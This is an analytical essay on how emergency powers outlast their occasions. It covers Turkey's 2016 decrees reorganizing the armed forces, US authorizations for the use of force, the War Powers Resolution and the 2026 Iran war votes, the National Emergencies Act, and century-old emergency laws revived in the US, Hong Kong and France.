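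Erdoğan could not make every change he wanted by decree. MaltaToday's *Erdogan to shut down military schools, rein in armed forces* reported that he also wanted the chief of the General Staff and the intelligence agency directly under him. That required a constitutional change, and therefore votes from the opposition.

### Schools and the presidential guard

Decree 669 closed the war colleges, the military high schools and the schools for non-commissioned officers. The government designed a new National Defence University, under the defence ministry, to replace them. The education authorities sent the cadets to civilian schools and universities according to their entrance exam scores. Cadets due to graduate that August received a civilian diploma but no commission, whatever they had done on 15 July, so the army lost a year's intake of officers.

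On 23 July Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım announced that the government would disband the presidential guard, a regiment of up to 2,500 soldiers, saying there was no need for one. By then the authorities had detained 283 of its members, according to TRT World, the Turkish state's English-language broadcaster. IBTimes UK's *Turkey to eliminate presidential guard after failed coup attempt* reports that Yıldırım accused guards of taking part in the raid on state television, where soldiers forced a presenter to read out a declaration of martial law.

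### Dismissals and immunity

Decree 667 allowed the authorities to dismiss any public servant they considered to have a "relation, connection or contact" with a group that the National Security Council had classed as a threat. For soldiers, the force commander proposed the dismissal, the chief of the General Staff gave a recommendation and the defence minister approved it. Within days the cabinet adopted a faster method, attaching lists of names to the decrees. Decree 669 discharged 1,389 military personnel. Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt Decree Law No. 669* lists Erdoğan's chief military aide and an aide to the chief of the General Staff among them. MaltaToday reported that by the end of July the discharges included about 40 per cent of Turkey's generals and admirals.

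By December the authorities had dismissed more than 100,000 public servants, according to the Venice Commission. That figure includes judges, teachers, academics and hospital doctors as well as soldiers and police. The government never officially published its criteria for dismissal. Officials told the commission that they weighed several signs together, including making payments to a bank linked to Gülen, using the encrypted messaging app ByLock, and having children at a Gülenist school. The authorities said that thousands of people got their jobs back after objecting.

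Dismissed officers lost their rank and their passports, and had 15 days to leave public housing. They could never again work for the state or a private security company. At the same time, Decree 668 protected people from legal, financial and criminal liability for what they did to suppress the coup attempt, the terrorist acts of 15 July and any actions that followed from them, and it backdated this protection to 15 July. Officers could therefore expect immunity if they carried out the government's orders, and had reason to fear being on the next dismissal list if they hesitated.

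The government said that officials needed reassurance when the decrees required them to depart from ordinary rules, such as the time limit for bringing a detainee before a judge, and that they remained responsible for personal crimes. The Venice Commission feared that the clause would also seem to cover the ill-treatment of prisoners, and urged the government to repeal it.

### The Constitutional Court's refusal

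The Republican People's Party (CHP), the main opposition party, asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the decrees. It argued that emergency measures must be temporary, but these provisions permanently reorganized institutions. On 12 October 2016 the court dismissed the request against Decrees 668 and 669 for lack of jurisdiction. Article 148 of the constitution barred challenges before the court to the form or substance of emergency decrees.

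The court had worked around this article in two 1991 rulings, which it followed in 1992 and 2003. It held that it could decide whether a decree really was an emergency decree. A decree had to concern matters that the emergency made necessary and could apply only in the area and for the period of the emergency. The court reviewed any provision that failed this test as an ordinary decree. Governments could still issue emergency decrees freely but could not use them to change the law permanently.

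The Turkish Constitutional Court's *Press Release Concerning the Decisions on the Decree Laws* (2016) explains why the court abandoned this approach. To decide whether an emergency makes a provision necessary, a judge has to examine its content, which Article 148 forbids. The court noted that in 1991 it had refused to review a ban on lawsuits against the emergency acts of regional governors, because it regarded the ban as a genuine emergency measure, but in 2003 it had annulled a provision with the same content. It reasoned that Article 148 would mean nothing if judges could reclassify any provision they disliked.

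The court had a point about its inconsistency, and its reading follows the text. But its ruling left no one outside parliament to enforce the constitution's limit on what emergency decrees could cover. Later that month the cabinet used an emergency decree to abolish the election of university rectors by teaching staff. *State of Emergency, State of Emergency Decree-Laws and the Legal Situation* (2019), an article in the Ankara Bar Review, cites this change as unrelated to the emergency. Levent Gök, who had brought the CHP's case, called the ruling a "legal scandal", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Constitutional Court rejects CHP’s appeal to annul decree laws*.

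On 4 August the court had also applied a decree itself, dismissing two of its own members under Decree 667, a decision analysed in *Firing Bench-mates* (2017). The Venice Commission thought the court had in essence confirmed the decree's validity before anyone could challenge it. Nobody can tell whether the dismissals influenced the October ruling.

After the refusal, the court could review the decrees only once parliament had turned them into ordinary laws, so parliament's delay also delayed the court's review. The court upheld the immunity clauses in 2020, as the Arrested Lawyers Initiative's *Turkish Constitutional Court upholds the impunity provisions introduced with emergency decrees* (2020) reports. Individuals could still complain to the court that the state had violated their rights, and more than 45,000 had done so by early November 2016. A justice of the court argues in *The Turkish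 Constitutional Court During the State of Emergency* (2023) that the court protected rights better in such cases. These complaints could bring redress to a dismissed officer but could not undo the reorganization of the gendarmerie.

### The government's case and the commission's verdict

The government had a strong case for acting quickly. Part of the army had attacked parliament, and nobody knew how many conspirators still commanded troops. The Venice Commission accepted that the emergency was justified and that the state had to rid the army, the police and the courts of people clearly implicated in the coup. It allowed states more discretion over these posts than over others because the people who hold them exercise state authority.

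The reforms also had a democratic rationale. The army had already carried out three coups, and DW wrote that the military could come under full civilian control for the first time. Many democracies put their force commanders under a civilian defence minister.

The commission nevertheless concluded that the government had gone beyond what the constitution and international law allowed. In its view, the government could have suspended suspected officials instead of dismissing them, and frozen the assets of suspect organizations instead of confiscating them. Lasting changes to institutions should have waited for ordinary legislation after the emergency. The commission did not think parliament's later approval remedied these faults, because people in a crisis expect radical measures and leave little room for critical debate. It also thought that, after so many dismissals, the government's claim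 of a threat of another coup was "highly speculative," though it left open whether the October extension was justified.

Its criticism of the method is more persuasive than any objection to civilian control itself. The old arrangement had let the army act against elected governments. The decrees reduced that danger but gave the president and a few ministers more power over every armed service while neither parliament nor the court was checking them. Hitler's government had likewise taken control of the police by emergency decree before it turned to parliament, though in Turkey an actual armed revolt came first.

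### Deputies, the referendum and the 2018 law

In May 2016, two months before the coup attempt, parliament passed a constitutional amendment lifting the immunity of deputies who faced criminal proceedings. In early November, days before parliament voted on Decrees 668 and 669, police arrested the two leaders of the pro-Kurdish Peoples' Democratic Party and several of its other deputies. The arrests removed some of the government's sharpest critics from the debate, though they did not decide the votes, because the governing party had a majority without the arrested deputies.

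On 21 January 2017 parliament adopted constitutional amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and gave the president the cabinet's powers, including a power to issue decrees outside emergencies. Voters narrowly approved them on 16 April, while the emergency was still in force. The state had closed 190 media outlets since July 2016, although it had allowed some to reopen, according to official figures quoted in the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* (2017).

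The emergency ended in July 2018. A week later parliament passed a law that kept some of its powers, including longer police custody in terrorism cases and the dismissal of public servants for alleged terrorist links, both for three years. Officials could therefore keep using these powers without parliament voting to extend the emergency again.

### What still stands in 2026

The government issued 32 emergency decrees, and the Arrested Lawyers Initiative notes that parliament turned them into ordinary law. The reorganization therefore outlasted the emergency. In 2026 the gendarmerie and the coast guard still belong to the interior ministry, the force commanders answer to the defence minister, and the National Defence University trains the officers. The police have taken over protecting the president. A presidential decree examined in the Turkish Constitutional Court's *Esas Sayısı 2024/190*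 created police posts for the head of presidential protection and two deputies.

The cabinet made these changes in the summer of 2016 without a vote. Parliament could reverse most of them by an ordinary law, but that would take a majority willing to oppose a president who now controls more of the state than the cabinet did then.

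## Open-ended authorizations of force in the United States

Turkey's parliament could undo most of the 2016 decrees by an ordinary majority. The US Congress usually needs two thirds of each house to take back a war power that a simple majority granted, because the president can veto the repeal. Congress granted such powers almost unanimously in 1964 and 2001. In 2026 President Trump went to war with Iran without any authorization, and majorities in both houses could not make him stop.

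### Two short texts

Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution on 7 August 1964, after President Lyndon Johnson reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers. Historians now think the second attack never happened. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2, with Wayne Morse and Ernest Gruening opposed.

The first section of the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution supported the president's determination to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and "to prevent further aggression". The second section declared the country prepared to use armed force, "as the President determines", to help any state covered by the Southeast Asia Collective Defense Treaty that requested assistance. South Vietnam was one of these states, and President Johnson relied on the resolution to send more than half a million troops there.

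Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Senate voted 98 to 0 and the House 420 to 1, with Barbara Lee of California opposed. Congress had rejected a White House draft that would also have let the president act to deter and pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. The final text let the president use force against the nations, organizations or persons "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did.

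| | Gulf of Tonkin Resolution | 2001 AUMF |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy | None named in the operative sections | Those behind the September attacks and those who harboured them, as the president determines |
| Place | Southeast Asia, by way of the treaty | None |
| Aim | Repel attacks, prevent further aggression, defend treaty states | Prevent further international terrorism against the United States by the same enemies |
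| End | When the president finds the region secure, or when Congress passes a concurrent resolution | None |

The 2001 AUMF defines the enemy more narrowly than the Tonkin resolution, because it ties the use of force to one event, but it is otherwise looser. Congress could end the Tonkin resolution by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but the president does not sign. The AUMF has no termination provision. Its drafters also stated that it satisfied the War Powers Resolution of 1973, so the 60-day limit in that act does not apply to operations that the AUMF covers.

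### From al-Qaeda to "associated forces"

The phrase "associated forces" does not appear in the 2001 law. Government lawyers developed it in disputes over whom the military could detain. In 2009 the Obama administration argued in the Guantánamo cases that the law covered members of the Taliban, al-Qaeda and forces associated with them. Its lawyers argued that the law of war lets a state fight those who join its enemy. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, later defined an associated force as an organized armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda against the United States or its partners. Congress used the phrase in a detention provision of the defence act for 2012.

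On this reading, the president could extend the law to groups that had not existed in 2001, such as al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. The Obama administration first applied the law to individual members of al-Shabaab in Somalia who had ties to al-Qaeda, then in late 2016 to the whole group. By then it was citing the law for operations in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

The Islamic State was the hardest case. Al-Qaeda had expelled it in February 2014, and the two were fighting each other when the administration began bombing it in Syria that September. The administration's lawyers could not plausibly call it a force fighting alongside al-Qaeda, so they argued that it was the same organization the United States had fought in Iraq since 2004, under a new name. The group's history gives this argument some support, but it means the law still covers an enemy that has left the alliance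 that brought it under the law.

In February 2015 President Obama sent Congress a draft authorization against the Islamic State that would have expired after three years. Neither house voted on it, though both kept funding the campaign. This let members avoid a recorded vote on a popular war and left the executive with a power that had no end date.

### Repealing old authorizations

Congress repealed the Tonkin resolution in a law on foreign military sales that President Nixon signed in January 1971. Nixon continued the war, claiming authority as commander in chief to protect the troops while he withdrew them. The United States stopped bombing Cambodia in August 1973, after Congress cut off funding. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* treats that funding ban as what finally forced Nixon to stop.

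Two Iraq authorizations stayed in force for more than 20 years. The 1991 law let the first President Bush drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and the 2002 law let his son invade Iraq. In 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 law as one of its grounds for killing the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. The Senate voted 66 to 30 in March 2023 to repeal them, but the House did not take up the bill. The annual defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 repealed both laws.

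The defence act that repealed the Iraq authorizations left the 2001 AUMF in force. Those authorizations were easier to repeal because no current operation depended on them and because the president wanted the act. A president who still uses an authorization has a strong reason to veto its repeal.

### The War Powers Resolution

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in November 1973 over Nixon's veto, by 284 to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate. It rests on the view that a president may send forces into combat without Congress's approval only after an attack on the United States or its forces.

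The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must end their use within 60 days unless Congress authorizes it, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Section 5(c) lets Congress order him to remove the forces earlier by passing a concurrent resolution.

The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit works like a sunset clause, since the president is supposed to withdraw forces if Congress does nothing. But the resolution does not define "hostilities", so the executive has decided for itself when the limit applies.

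The Iran war began on 28 February 2026 and reached the 60-day limit on 1 May. That day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on 7 April, as CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* reports. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, believed the ceasefire had "reset" the clock. But the US Navy had begun blockading Iranian ports in April, and PolitiFact noted that hostilities continued periodically. Three inspectors general also opened a joint review that the law requires only for operations longer than 60 days, according to DeChalus, Ferris and Kim, in *House votes to limit Trump's Iran war powers in remarkable rebuke*.

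Fighting resumed on 7 July, and Trump sent Congress a new notification. Just Security calls treating each round of strikes as a separate war "salami-slicing" and notes that administrations of both parties have done it. Even if the clock had restarted on 7 July, it would have run out in early September, and the war was still going on in December.

In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, the legal scholar Scott Anderson (2026) argues that the act was only beginning to matter when its 60-day deadline passed. The repeated votes of 2026 support his view, since the act's special procedures let members force them against party leaders' wishes. But the deadline did not end the fighting.

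### *Chadha* and the price of recovery

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the immigration service suspended his deportation. The House, voting alone, reversed that decision, as the immigration law allowed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto". It held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by a measure that passes both houses and goes to the president.

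*Chadha* concerned a veto by the House alone, but the requirement to send measures to the president may also invalidate vetoes by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without the president's signature. The ruling cast doubt on section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution, and Congress lost a similar power to end national emergencies. The Tonkin resolution's termination clause would have had the same defect if it had still been in force.

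Congress responded in 1983 with a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which do go to the president and have the force of law once enacted. *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (Anderson, 2026) explains that this procedure works only in the Senate. There it avoids the filibuster, the rule that usually lets 41 senators block a bill. In the House, members can force a vote only on concurrent resolutions. The two houses therefore tend to vote on different kinds of measure, and the kind that is easier to pass in the House has doubtful legal force.

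Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The president can therefore keep a war power with the support of 34 senators, even if the whole House opposes him. Trump vetoed joint resolutions on the war in Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020. The Senate's attempts to override these vetoes got 53 and 49 votes.

A simple majority can authorize force, but a filibuster can raise the threshold in the Senate to 60 votes. The authorizations of 1964 and 2001 passed almost unanimously, so they would have met a much higher threshold. Later members who want to end such an authorization against the president's wishes need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

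### The votes of June 2026

On 3 June the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. The Senate adopted it by 50 to 48 on 23 June. It was the first time both houses had passed such a resolution under section 5(c). If it had been a joint resolution and Trump had vetoed it, an override at the same turnout would have required 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate, which is 67 and 16 more than the resolution received.

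| Vote in 2026 | Yes | No | Two thirds of those voting | Yes votes short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 3 June | 215 | 208 | 282 | 67 |
| Senate, 23 June | 50 | 48 | 66 | 16 |
| House, 23 July | 214 | 208 | 282 | 68 |
| Senate, 23 July | 47 | 49 | 64 | 17 |
| House, 15 September | 220 | 204 | 283 | 63 |
| Senate, 24 September | 49 | 50 | 66 | 17 |
| Senate, 19 November | 48 | 51 | 66 | 18 |

A White House official told reporters that the June resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The official blamed Republican absences and claimed that there were no hostilities to end. The official had a point about the absences, because the resolution would have failed on a tie if the two Republicans who did not vote, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, had both voted no. The fighting resumed two weeks later,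 which undercut the claim about hostilities.

Administration officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, also called war powers resolutions unconstitutional, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the Democrat who sponsored the measure, insisted that it was binding.

The campaign group Demand Progress defends Meeks' view in *H.Con.Res.86 Is a Binding Directive Under the War Powers Resolution & Constitution*. It argues that in *Chadha* the House tried to take back a power that Congress had delegated. It says Congress never delegated the power to attack Iran, so Congress is using section 5(c) to enforce a limit the Constitution already sets. No court has ruled on section 5(c).

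Anderson describes the more common view, that section 5(c) is probably invalid under *Chadha* because it makes a legal duty depend on a measure Congress never sends to the president. Demand Progress has found a real difference between the cases, but if the war was unlawful from the start, Trump already had a duty to stop and the resolution did not create it. If the war was lawful until Congress objected, the resolution changed his legal position, which *Chadha* forbids Congress to do without sending him the measure.

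A nonbinding resolution can still matter in court. The executive claims that presidents may use force without Congress's approval when important national interests are at stake and the operation falls short of a "war" in the constitutional sense, and it cites a long history of Congress letting them do so. Anderson points out that a vote by both houses against a particular war is strong evidence that Congress has not accepted it. The vote would also matter under the test Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952, when the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

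Courts usually refuse to hear disputes over war powers. Some have suggested that they might decide one if Congress and the president had reached a clear impasse, but no court has yet done so on that basis.

### From the summer to the elections

The day after the Senate adopted the concurrent resolution, which could not become law, Trump met Republican senators, and several key ones changed their votes. A joint resolution by Senator Tim Kaine, which could have become law and which the Senate had moved forward in May, then failed to advance.

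In July the House adopted a second concurrent resolution, which also covered ground troops, and the Senate failed to pass a similar measure. The House passed a third in September by its widest margin yet. On 24 September the Senate rejected a House-passed resolution by one vote.

Democrats won 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 House seats on 3 November, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. Yet Senate support for an Iran war powers resolution fell in the first vote after the election. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had voted yes in September, now voted no. He told CBS News that the measure was "just a statement from Congress" and that he had already made that statement. His answer shows that members have little reason to keep using a check that has no legal force.

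The new majorities will still be 32 votes short of an override in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Counting senators who cross party lines narrows the Senate gap by only one vote. Susan Collins, Bill Cassidy and Tillis, three of the five Republican senators who had supported at least one of these resolutions, will be gone. If John Fetterman keeps voting no, and Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul keep voting yes, supporters will have 57 of the 67 votes they need. ETV Bharat's *Mr Veto* (2026) describes how Trump prepared for the new Congress by putting a cap with the word "Veto" on his desk.

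The elections change what a simple majority can do without the president. Anderson notes that each house has sued in its own name before, and Meeks has proposed that the House sue over the war. A Democratic speaker could bring that case in January. The two houses could also change their own rules by concurrent resolution to guarantee a vote on cutting off funds.

### The fight over money

Congress's control over funding puts the burden of reaching agreement back on the president. A war continues if Congress and the president cannot agree on a bill to end it, but government funding stops if they cannot agree on a spending bill. Trump loses little by vetoing a free-standing resolution, but he needs a funding law, and he has asked for $67 billion for the war on top of a much larger defence budget, according to Zengerle (2026) in *Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*.

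On 1 December Senators Tammy Duckworth, Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed an amendment to the funding bill due by 11 December. It would bar the Pentagon from paying for force against Iran, including the naval blockade, until Congress authorizes it, with exceptions for defence against attack, intelligence work, support for allies and evacuations. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats until January, so they need Democratic votes to reach the 60 required to pass the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026).

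By 2 December the parties had not reached a deal. Republicans said the wording could not pass, but Murkowski thought some limits were possible if they left the president free to act in defence. Some Democrats also had doubts, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted narrower language on the blockade (Common Dreams' *Senate Democrats Finalize Proposal to Cut Off Funds*).

Just Security favours a permanent funding cutoff. Two bills from the Biden years would automatically cut off money for any offensive operation that Congress has not authorized, and would shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days. The cutoff would take effect without a vote, so a president could not veto it. But he could veto the bills, and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities to enact them.

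A funding ban also depends on officials obeying it. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, reports that in response to some recent laws, the administration has denied that Congress can limit its power over the Pentagon or has simply refused to comply. But spending money against a ban is a crime, which gives officials a personal reason to comply that a concurrent resolution does not.

### The case for broad authorizations

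The case for broad wording was strong in September 2001. Nobody yet knew exactly who had organized the attacks, where they would hide or which governments would protect them. If the law had named only al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, the group's members would have had a reason to cross a border or change its name, and many did cross into Pakistan. An announced end date can also encourage an enemy to wait for it.

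Broad authority can also strengthen a president's position in negotiations. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, opposed the June resolution because he thought it would weaken American leverage in the peace talks with Iran. Both talks and more fighting followed, but because Trump ignored the resolution, these events provide little evidence about whether a binding limit would have helped or hurt.

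A further argument is that refusing a broad authorization does not keep a president from fighting. Eight months before the war with Iran, Anderson (2025) wrote in *The Law of Going to War With Iran* that the executive branch probably thought Trump could attack without a vote, and Trump later did so. Even a vague authorization gives members of Congress and judges a text to measure the president's actions against. Members made real use of this in 2001 when they removed from the draft the clause on pre-empting any future terrorism.

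These arguments justify defining the enemy and the place broadly better than they justify leaving out an end date. Congress can move quickly when it agrees. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and passed the AUMF within three days of the September 11 attacks, so it could have renewed that law every few years without leaving the troops exposed. An enemy might wait for a deadline, but in 2003 or 2005 it could easily have predicted renewal, because support for fighting al-Qaeda was still overwhelming. By 2014 a renewal vote would have forced members to decide whether the war should extend to the Islamic State.

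Even with an end date, Congress might have voted to renew the authorization. A War on the Rocks analysis, summarized in Lebanon24's *صلاحيات الحرب*, counts 89 resolutions against unauthorized wars since 1983, 73 of them during Trump's two terms. It argues that Congress mostly tolerates presidents who use force to maintain American dominance and resists them when they try to withdraw troops from abroad. If that is right, members do not want some of the power they could recover, though an end date would still have made them put that choice on record.

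## Old emergency statutes used without a new vote

The members of Congress who passed the 2001 AUMF knew which enemy they had in mind, but an emergency statute can still be used after everyone who voted for it has died. In March 2025 President Trump used the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to send Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, and he did not need Congress to approve this new use.

Old emergency powers stay available because legislators have little reason to repeal a dormant law. The executive can then search old laws for wording that can be stretched to cover a purpose the current legislature has refused to support. Goitein gives the example of Trump declaring a national emergency in 2019 to pay for the border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused the money.

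Justice Neil Gorsuch warned, in a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that when judges read a doubtful statute as granting a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to get the power back. A reply on the legal site Lawfare argues that Congress can resist in other ways even when the president threatens a veto.

### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

In the early 1970s, four national emergencies were still in force in the United States, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers based on them two years later and set a procedure for declaring future emergencies.

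The president declares an emergency by proclamation. The act does not define an emergency, but it requires him to name the laws he intends to use.

The declaration then lets him use those laws. Goitein cites the Brennan Center's count of 137 provisions that a president can activate. Michigan Public (2025) gave the center's total as 150. The difference is probably the provisions that only Congress can activate, and an older Brennan Center list had 13 of those. Diamond found that nearly 100 provisions set no meaningful condition beyond the declaration itself.

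An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before that date, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1622*. Congress does not have to approve the renewal.

Every six months, each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency, according to the text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* explains that both houses treat this as permission to vote if a member introduces a resolution. If nobody does, the six months pass without a vote.

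Congress can end an emergency only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. It did so in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency a month before he had planned to end it himself. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border-wall emergency. President Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

Ending an emergency is therefore much harder than renewing one. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 were still in force in February 2026. The oldest began with the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Trump declared nine new emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, while Biden declared 11 in four years.

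Some of the most forceful emergency laws do not depend on the 1976 act. Of the five below, only the economic powers act requires a declaration under the 1976 act.

| Law | Enacted | Original occasion | New use | Age at new use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien Enemies Act (US) | 1798 | Expected war with France | Removing alleged gang members, 2025 | 226 years |
| National Guard call-up law (US) | 1903 | Reform of the state militias | Troops in cities, 2025 | 122 years |
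| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | 1977 | Replacing a wartime trade law in peacetime | Tariffs, 2025 | 47 years |
| Emergency Regulations Ordinance (Hong Kong) | 1922 | Seamen's strike | Ban on masks, 2019 | 97 years |
| State of emergency law (France) | 1955 | Algerian War | Response to the Paris attacks, 2015 | 60 years |

### The Alien Enemies Act

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and remove citizens of an enemy country during a declared war, or during an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. Presidents used it during the War of 1812 and the two world wars.

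On 14 March 2025 Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. American intelligence agencies had rejected this claim, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck, who reviewed the litigation in August 2026. The next day a federal judge in Washington ordered the government to stop removing people under the proclamation, but the government refused to turn back planes already in the air. According to Goitein, it sent 137 people to El Salvador under the act, most of whom had no criminal record.

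On 7 April the Supreme Court lifted the judge's order by five votes to four, ruling that detainees had to sue in the districts where they were held. But it also required the government to give them notice and enough time to go to court. Early on 19 April, it barred the government from removing a group of detainees in northern Texas who seemed about to be sent away before they could do so.

In September 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that the proclamation was unlawful, because an invasion or predatory incursion requires at least some military action. The Associated Press' *Appeals court rules Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport members* reports that Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, calling the majority's approach "contrary to more than 200 years of precedent". The full court then set the panel's ruling aside and agreed to hear the case again. Meanwhile,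 the government deported the three men who had brought the case, using ordinary immigration law. The Fifth Circuit's *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2026) dismissed their appeal in August because the court could no longer give them any relief.

Vladeck considers this a defeat for the government, which has apparently removed nobody under the act since 15 March 2025. He thinks the government chose to end the case because it expected to lose in the Supreme Court. But no binding ruling prevents this president or a later one from using the same theory. Congress has not repealed the act, although Democrats reintroduced a bill to do so in January 2025.

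### The National Guard in American cities

State governors normally command the National Guard, a force of part-time soldiers. Under section 12406 of the US military code, the president can take command of them during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. Before 2025, only President Nixon had relied on this section alone, during a postal strike in 1970.

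Trump used it in June 2025 after protests in Los Angeles against immigration arrests. His order did not name the city, and Goitein points out that it allowed deployments anywhere in the country where people were protesting against federal operations or were likely to, even without violence. An appeals court let the Los Angeles deployment continue, holding that judges could review the president's decision but owed it great deference. When he sent troops to Portland, Oregon, a judge he had appointed blocked the deployment, finding his assessment "simply untethered to the facts".

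On 4 October Trump took command of 300 members of the Illinois Guard against the governor's wishes, and the resulting Chicago case reached the Supreme Court. Both sides had assumed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers such as immigration agents, so they argued about whether those officers could cope. Just Security reports that Marty Lederman, a law professor who was not a party, told the Court that the phrase meant the professional military. The justices asked both sides to address this reading.

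The Supreme Court provisionally adopted this reading in *Trump v. Illinois* on 23 December 2025, by six votes to three. Under it, the president would have to be unable to execute the laws with the army. A law of 1878 generally forbids the army to execute the laws, so he would first need some other legal authority to use soldiers for law enforcement, and the government had not identified any. Justice Samuel Alito objected that Illinois had given up this argument in the lower courts.

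Trump announced on 31 December that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Congress had passed no law to stop the deployments. The ruling did not settle whether courts can review the president's findings, and it did not address the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the ruling might lead presidents to send regular troops instead of the Guard.

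### Tariffs under the economic powers act

Unlike the laws of 1798 and 1903, the economic powers act was in constant use, mostly for sanctions. Trump used it for a new purpose in early 2025, when he declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and then imposed tariffs on nearly every country. At one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a House committee has 15 calendar days to act on such a resolution before members can force a vote. In March, the House majority had adopted a rule that no remaining day of that year's session would count toward the 15. The House did not vote to end the Canadian emergency until February 2026, days before the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs.

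The act lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Roberts wrote that these two words, which are 16 words apart, could not support the power the government claimed. Six justices held that the words did not include a power to tax. The act lists nine things a president may do, and none is raising revenue. When Congress has allowed presidents to set tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and often limited the rate or how long the tariff could last.

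Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorization for a power of great economic or political importance. He rejected an exception for emergency laws, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. The Court did not decide whether a trade deficit was an emergency. In dissent, Kavanaugh thought the president could impose most of the same tariffs under other laws.

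### Hong Kong's ordinance of 1922

Hong Kong's colonial legislature passed the Emergency Regulations Ordinance in a single day, during a seamen's strike. It let the governor make "any regulations whatsoever" that he thought desirable in the public interest whenever he considered there was an emergency or public danger. When China took over the city in 1997, the power passed to the chief executive, who acts with an appointed council.

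On 4 October 2019, after four months of protests, Hong Kong's Chief Executive, Carrie Lam, used the ordinance to ban masks at public gatherings. The legislature was in recess. Twenty-four opposition members went to court, and in November two judges held that the ordinance was unconstitutional as far as it covered public danger, because it gave the executive a general power to make law. The next day a spokesman for a body under China's national legislature said that the city's courts had no authority to decide such questions.

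The Court of Appeal restored the ordinance in April 2020, and the Court of Final Appeal upheld both the ordinance and the whole mask ban that December. It reasoned that the executive had not become a lawmaker, because the legislature could annul the regulations and judges could review them. This offered little protection in practice, since government supporters held the majority in the legislature.

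In July 2020 Lam used the ordinance again to postpone September's legislative election by a year, citing the pandemic. Opposition parties had hoped to win a majority, which would have let them annul her regulations. Hong Kong is the most serious of the five cases for legislative checks, because the executive used the old power to decide when voters could replace the legislature that supervised it.

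### France's law of 1955

The French law lets officials impose curfews, confine people to their homes and search premises without a judge's warrant. Since 1960 the cabinet has been able to declare a state of emergency, but only parliament can extend it beyond 12 days.

The French cabinet declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of November 2015, and needed a vote in parliament within two weeks to keep it in force. The National Assembly approved a three-month extension by 551 votes to 6, and no senator voted against it. Parliament also rewrote the 1955 emergency law, removing a power to censor the press and requiring the government to keep both houses informed. But it widened the power of house arrest, which had applied to people whose activities were dangerous, to cover anyone officials had serious reasons to regard as a threat.

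Officials soon used this power to put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest before the climate conference in Paris. France's highest administrative court upheld the orders, ruling that the grounds for house arrest did not have to be related to the danger that had prompted the emergency. The Constitutional Council accepted most of the law, but in February 2016 it struck down the provision that allowed computer data to be copied during searches.

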